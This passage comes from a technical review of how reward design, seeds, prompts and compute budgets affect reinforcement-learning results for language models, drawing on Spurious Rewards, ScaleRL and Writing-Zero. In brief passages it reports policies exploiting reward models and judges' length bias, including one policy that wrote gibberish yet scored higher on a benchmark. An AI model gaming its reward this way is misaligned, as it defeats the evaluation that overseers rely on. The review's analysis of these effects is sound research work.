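| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 38.6 | 36.8 | 25.8 |

Exact match and probability gave similar results, which suggests that a binary reward does little harm when the policy succeeds fairly often. The comparison is imperfect because the reward scales also differed. The exact-match reward was 100 for a correct answer and 10 for a wrong one in the right format, so the same β of 0.001 restrained the exact-match policy much less. The likelihood rewards also train the policy directly on the reference answer, because they depend on the probability the policy assigns to it.

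With greedy decoding, the log-probability reward did about as well as exact match, but with sampling it scored 7 to 13 points lower. The cause is probably the shape of the logarithm. Raising a probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much reward as raising it from 0.1 to 1, so the policy learns to keep some probability on every plausible answer and sometimes samples a wrong one. Errors in the reference answers can't explain the gap because every reward used the same answers, and sparsity can't explain it because the log-probability always gives a signal.

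On long answers, the result depends on how sparse the reward is. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also trained on mathematical proofs, where the reference tokens had an average log-probability of −1.29 under the starting Llama model. At that rate, a 200-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-112}$. The probability reward was practically zero for every sample, and the policy did not improve. The log-probability reward improved the policy, but only to the level of ordinary fine-tuning on the proofs, and the reasoning shrank from 474 tokens to 9.

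The team tried a stronger KL penalty to prevent that collapse. It preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less likely.

### Partial credit in a search agent

Sparse rewards can also be a problem for short answers if the policy is weak. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They used GRPO with five attempts per question and changed only the reward. Exact match gives 1 for the right words and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, so "Pierre Curie" earns 0.5 when the answer is "Marie Curie". The last version adds a minimum of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format.

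| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |
| Token F1 | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Token F1 with a minimum for format | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |

Each score is the share of exactly correct answers across seven benchmarks, using the run's best checkpoint in the first 180 steps. The exact-match reward scored lowest with every seed, even though the benchmarks measured the same thing it rewarded. Partial credit worked better, although it is a less accurate reward because it gives credit for wrong answers.

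Jayadas and colleagues think the reason is ties. Early in training, the policy answered correctly about 5% of the time. If that rate applied to every question, all five attempts would fail in 77% of groups, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups under an exact-match reward. With 16 attempts the figure would be 44%, so a larger group might help as much as a different reward. The team did not record how often groups tied, but the exact-match runs had the smallest gradients, which fits this explanation. The exact-match policies also failed to finish on 23% of multi-step questions, compared with 13% for token F1 and 5% for the version with a minimum.

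Partial credit is not always better. Jayadas and colleagues cite a study of larger search agents in which a token F1 reward did worse than an exact-match reward because the policy stopped giving final answers.

### A learned reward with two values

In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a learned reward with only two values. For each writing prompt, they picked one of the policy's responses at random as a reference. A judge model trained on human preferences compared the other responses with the reference. A response that beat the reference got an advantage of 1 and any other got −1, with no further normalization. They discarded groups in which nearly all the verdicts agreed.

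When training started from the pretrained Qwen3-32B, the new method scored 3.84 on the team's own writing test, while GRPO with an ordinary reward model scored 2.83. The GRPO policy ended up writing gibberish, yet it scored higher on a public writing benchmark. Its responses averaged 417 tokens of unnecessary explanation, compared with 58 for the new method. When training started from a fine-tuned model, the gap was much smaller, and human judges preferred the new method's response 28 times and the GRPO policy's 18 times, with 120 ties.

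The judge predicted preferences on the team's writing data less accurately than the ordinary reward model (57.5% against 64.7% on one test), so a lower error rate can't explain its advantage. A difference in systematic errors probably explains it, since the GRPO policy exploited its reward model thoroughly. But Jia and colleagues changed the judge, the number of reward values and the algorithm together, so the two-valued reward may have contributed little.

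### Reward source against reward distribution

Learned rewards are nearly always continuous and checked rewards are often binary, so a comparison of the two usually changes both the source of the reward and whether it is continuous or binary. The table separates these two properties and lists tests of the three disputed settings. Likelihood rewards count as checked here because they depend on a reference answer.

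| Reward | Standard-deviation division | Critic | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, continuous | Removing it helped (Li and colleagues) | Critic-free methods beat PPO (Ahmadian and colleagues; Bhaskar and colleagues) | Human ratings improved with one (Ouyang and colleagues), but early stopping may do as well (Gao and colleagues) |
| Learned, binary | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Checked, continuous | Removing it fixed overconfident forecasts (Bereket and Leskovec) | No clear difference on forecasts (Bereket and Leskovec) | It preserved reasoning but lowered the reward on long answers (Kwiatkowski and colleagues) |
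| Checked, binary | Little effect (Li and colleagues), or dependent on difficulty (Ge and colleagues) | Depends on batch size and λ (Wei and colleagues) | Best without one (Hu and colleagues), though *Scaling Up RL* keeps it |

Jia and colleagues studied the case in the empty row, but they did not vary any of these settings separately. The evidence in the filled rows is also uneven. For critics with continuous checked rewards, it comes only from forecasting. Neither Lanchantin and colleagues nor Bhaskar and colleagues switched a critic or a KL penalty on and off under both kinds of reward.

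The empty row matters most for standard-deviation division. Removing the division helped with continuous rewards from both sources but made little difference with binary checked rewards, so the reward's distribution may matter more than its source. With any two-valued reward and 16 responses per prompt, division can change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of only about 2, however unreliable the judge is. If division still did serious harm with a binary learned reward, the small gaps between continuous scores could not fully explain the harm.

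## Base models, random seeds and compute budgets as causes of disagreement

Plesner and colleagues found that a checker could be wrong a fifth of the time with little effect on the trained policy. With some starting models, accuracy rises even when the reward has nothing to do with the answer. An ablation on such a model can show one variant clearly ahead for reasons unrelated to the reward. Random seeds and small compute budgets can also make a variant look better when it isn't.

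### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on maths problems and changed only the reward. The standard version rewarded correct answers. The format version rewarded any response with something in an answer box. The wrong-answer version used problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. The random version gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

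| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | 13.8 | 10.3 |

On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models rarely gained from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The OLMo models improved significantly only with correct rewards.

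Coin-toss rewards don't favor correct answers. If 60% of the answers are correct, then on average 60% of the rewarded answers and 60% of the penalized ones are correct, and GRPO's baseline makes the two effects cancel. *Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it, and those solutions were right far more often than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to over 90%. Before RL training, forcing the model to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points, but doing the same with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered accuracy by 22 points.

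The February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains from random rewards to ratio clipping. The upper clipping limit restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so random updates no longer cancel out and the policy shifts towards its most frequent behaviour. In the paper's tests, random rewards gave no reliable gain without clipping, though individual runs improved or worsened by chance.

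Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute this. They derive a bound on the clipping bias and conclude that the bias is too small to act as a learning signal, although clipping lowers entropy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, which conflicts with the earlier results.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifier errors, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The survey describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

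Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat template substantially lowers the base model's accuracy, so training may partly make up for an unsuitable prompt. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, scored the same base model at 64.3% on MATH-500 with settings tuned for it. From that baseline, the random-reward model's final score of 70.8% is a gain of 6.5 points instead of 21.4, though the trained model might also score higher with those settings. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

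### Ablations on a model that improves anyway

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training with random rewards produced about three quarters of the gain from training with correct rewards. A version of GRPO that beats another by a few points on this model may just bring out Python-style solutions sooner. Tests of clipping are especially hard to interpret, because clipping seemed to affect accuracy even when the rewards were random.

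Training both versions with random rewards as well would be a useful control. If the gap between them remained, it could not come from how well they use the reward. Testing a second model family also helps. Xiong and colleagues found the same top three methods, in the same order, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and on a Llama model, so their ranking is less likely to depend on quirks specific to Qwen.

The prompt also matters. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on sequences of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem, although there was never a problem to solve. Two labs could therefore disagree about a reward because their prompts elicited different behaviour from the starting model.

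### How large a lead on 30 questions must be

AIME has 30 questions a year, so one more correct answer raises a score by 3.3 points. If two models each answer every question correctly with probability $p$, and each gets $k$ attempts per question, chance alone will produce a gap larger than

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{30k}}$$

in about 5% of comparisons.

| Attempts per question | Gap needed near 50% accuracy (points) | Gap needed near 30% accuracy (points) |
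|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.3 | 23.2 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| 32 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

With one attempt, a model needs a lead of seven or eight questions. The formula overstates the noise somewhat because real questions differ in difficulty, and a model's score varies little on questions it almost always or almost never solves. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model that averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs, compared with 8.3 from the formula. Even with the smaller figure, two single runs would have to differ by about 13 points for the difference to be distinguishable from noise.

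They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Changing the sampling temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different computer clusters moved them by up to 8. Averaging eight attempts does not quite eliminate variation between seeds. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), an unchanged Qwen3-1.7B scored between 42.9% and 47.5% on AIME 2024 across three evaluation seeds.

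DAPO's higher clipping limit raised AIME accuracy by 2 points, averaged over 32 attempts. That is below the 4-point threshold, so the score alone doesn't establish that the change helped. The last change in DAPO's sequence, which refilled batches with groups containing both correct and incorrect answers, added 8 points, which is above the threshold.

Sampling more answers per question measures performance on the 30 AIME 2025 questions more precisely, but it doesn't show whether a gain extends to other questions. When Li and colleagues removed GRPO's standard-deviation division, the gain on AIME 2025 was slightly more than chance would explain with 256 answers per question, but they found no gain on their three other maths tests. If the effect of a change varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, its average over 30 questions has a standard error of 3.7 points, no matter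 how many answers are sampled per question.

Results also vary between training runs, which repeated tests of one finished model can't reveal. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with different seeds and got average scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. That range exceeded the effect of every change to the data or recipe in the study. This was supervised training, but reinforcement learning has the same problem, with the added randomness of sampled responses. Lian found that accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the KL coefficient, which could reflect either a real optimum at a middle value or variation between runs.

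When Hochlehnert and colleagues retested published models under common settings, many gains shrank or disappeared. LIMR, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, beat its starting model by 10 points on AIME 2024 but scored 0.9 points lower on AIME 2025. The 7-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero model, which Hu and colleagues trained with PPO and no KL penalty, improved more, rising from 3.3% to 19.7% on AIME 2024 and from 0% to 15.7% on AIME 2025. Their recipe worked, but the retest can't show which parts were responsible.

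### Final performance and speed

A recipe can also win because a study stopped too early. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing recipes, mostly for an 8-billion-parameter model on maths. They measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems throughout each run and fitted the curve

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

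Here $C$ is the compute spent, $R_0$ is the starting accuracy and $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$ is the compute at which the run achieves half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply accuracy rises. Three runs of the team's final recipe, ScaleRL, gave ceilings that agreed to within about 0.02, so the team treats smaller differences as noise.

In the early tests, two changes raised the ceiling considerably. One replaced DAPO's clipping with a loss that caps each token's weight but keeps its gradient. The other computed token probabilities at higher numerical precision, which raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Whether advantages were divided by the group's standard deviation, the batch's, or neither made little difference.

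The team then removed ScaleRL's components one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version reached a similar ceiling, and the main differences were in speed. Even the precision fix, so valuable in the early tests, mattered little for this model once the other changes were in place. An ablation can therefore be correct for one recipe and wrong for another. (The paper is inconsistent about how best to handle asynchronous training. Its abstract says the choice mainly affects speed, while an appendix says it also moves the ceiling.)

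Longer answers, a larger model and larger batches did raise the ceiling. Batch size is also the clearest example of a ranking that reverses. The table uses the paper's fitted values and assumes both runs start at 35% accuracy.

| GPU-hours | Batch of 768 responses | Batch of 2,048 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 48% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 49% |
| 35,000 | 61% | 61% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

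A team with 10,000 GPU-hours would be right to choose the smaller batch for its own budget, but wrong to recommend it for a run ten times as long. The budget at which the larger batch overtakes the smaller one depends on the assumed starting accuracy, and moves to about 45,000 GPU-hours if that accuracy is 20%.

The fitted ceilings also depend on the choice of curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the first half of their longest run, and it predicted an eventual accuracy of 100%. Their own curve predicted 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most teams' budgets. In its tests, a formula with no ceiling fitted the observed data about as well as one with a ceiling, and predictions for maths were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting. A ceiling estimated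 from a short run is therefore much less certain than one the run has nearly reached.

ScaleRL provides strong evidence on normalization for maths problems graded by a checker. But its ablations started from a recipe without a critic or a KL penalty, so they can't settle the disputes about either.

### Larger batches need a new learning rate

Some of the difference between batch sizes may come from tuning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, at Tencent, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on maths. When they multiplied the batch size by four, they doubled the learning rate, following the rule

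$$\eta(B) = \eta_0\sqrt{B/B_0},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and, in this formula, $B$ is the batch size. With this adjustment, batches of 512 to 8,192 responses learned about equally well from the same total number of responses. Beyond that range, the model needed 60% more responses to reach the same accuracy. PPO followed the same pattern, with a limit of about 2,048 responses.

When the Tencent team doubled GRPO's batch without changing the learning rate, the model needed 67% more responses to reach the target. Researchers who made the same choice could wrongly conclude that the model learns less from each response when batches are larger. Comparing runs after equal numbers of updates causes the opposite error, because the run with the larger batch has seen more data.

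This may explain part of ScaleRL's slow start with large batches, since its listed settings include only one learning rate. It doesn't contradict the higher ceiling, because the Tencent runs didn't test where training levels off. They used a few hundred thousand responses, whereas ScaleRL's longest run used about 15 million. Wei and colleagues also kept one policy learning rate across batch sizes, and retuning it could move the point where GRPO catches up with PPO.

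### Win rates in RLHF studies

RLHF studies often use more test prompts than AIME has questions. With 805 prompts, as in AlpacaEval, two equally good models would rarely score more than about 5 points apart by chance. But the score comes from a judge, and adding prompts doesn't remove the judge's bias.

Suppose a judge chooses the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A training change that only makes answers longer would then win 60% of comparisons. With 805 prompts, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the result looks reliable even though quality has not improved.

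A judge's bias towards longer answers could have affected Ahmadian and colleagues' comparison on Llama, where PPO's chat answers were far shorter than RLOO's. RLOO's answers may well have been better, but this bias would have widened the gap. If the reward model has the same bias, over-optimization will look like improvement in the judge's scores.

AlpacaEval's length correction reduces this problem but doesn't remove other preferences, such as for confident or heavily formatted answers. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking, as it did for online DPO and GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' Arena-Hard results. Using human judges doesn't fully solve the problem either, since Ziegler and colleagues' labelers favoured summaries that copied whole sentences.

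Repeated training runs are uncommon in this literature too, though Huang and colleagues used four seeds per model size. Bhaskar and colleagues relied on single runs. GRPO won nearly all their comparisons, which is much better evidence than a gap in any one comparison, but it doesn't rule out a fault shared by all the PPO runs.

### Ablation claims that survive

The most reliable findings are large failures with a known cause. Shah and colleagues saw training collapse with K3 in the reward at every penalty strength they tested and on two model families, as the gradient calculation predicts. GRPO's overconfident forecasts are also a reliable finding, because Bereket and Leskovec reproduced them in a simulation with no pretrained language model, where neither contamination nor Python habits could contribute. VAPO's drop from 60% to 11% without critic pretraining is far too large to be evaluation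 noise, though the result applies only to that recipe.

Khatri and colleagues' long runs support the view that the choice of normalization matters little for final accuracy on maths tasks scored by a checker. *Tricks or Traps* and Ge and colleagues disagree about which divisor is better, but they used smaller compute budgets and different models, so both could be right about early training.

Many RLVR studies disagree by 2 or 3 points, and a lead of that size from one training run doesn't justify a general rule. Neither does a ranking from a single compute budget or from Qwen models alone. The dispute over the KL penalty is harder to dismiss because Hu and colleagues' maths scores and Ouyang and colleagues' human ratings measured different qualities under different rewards, and more seeds would not make them comparable.
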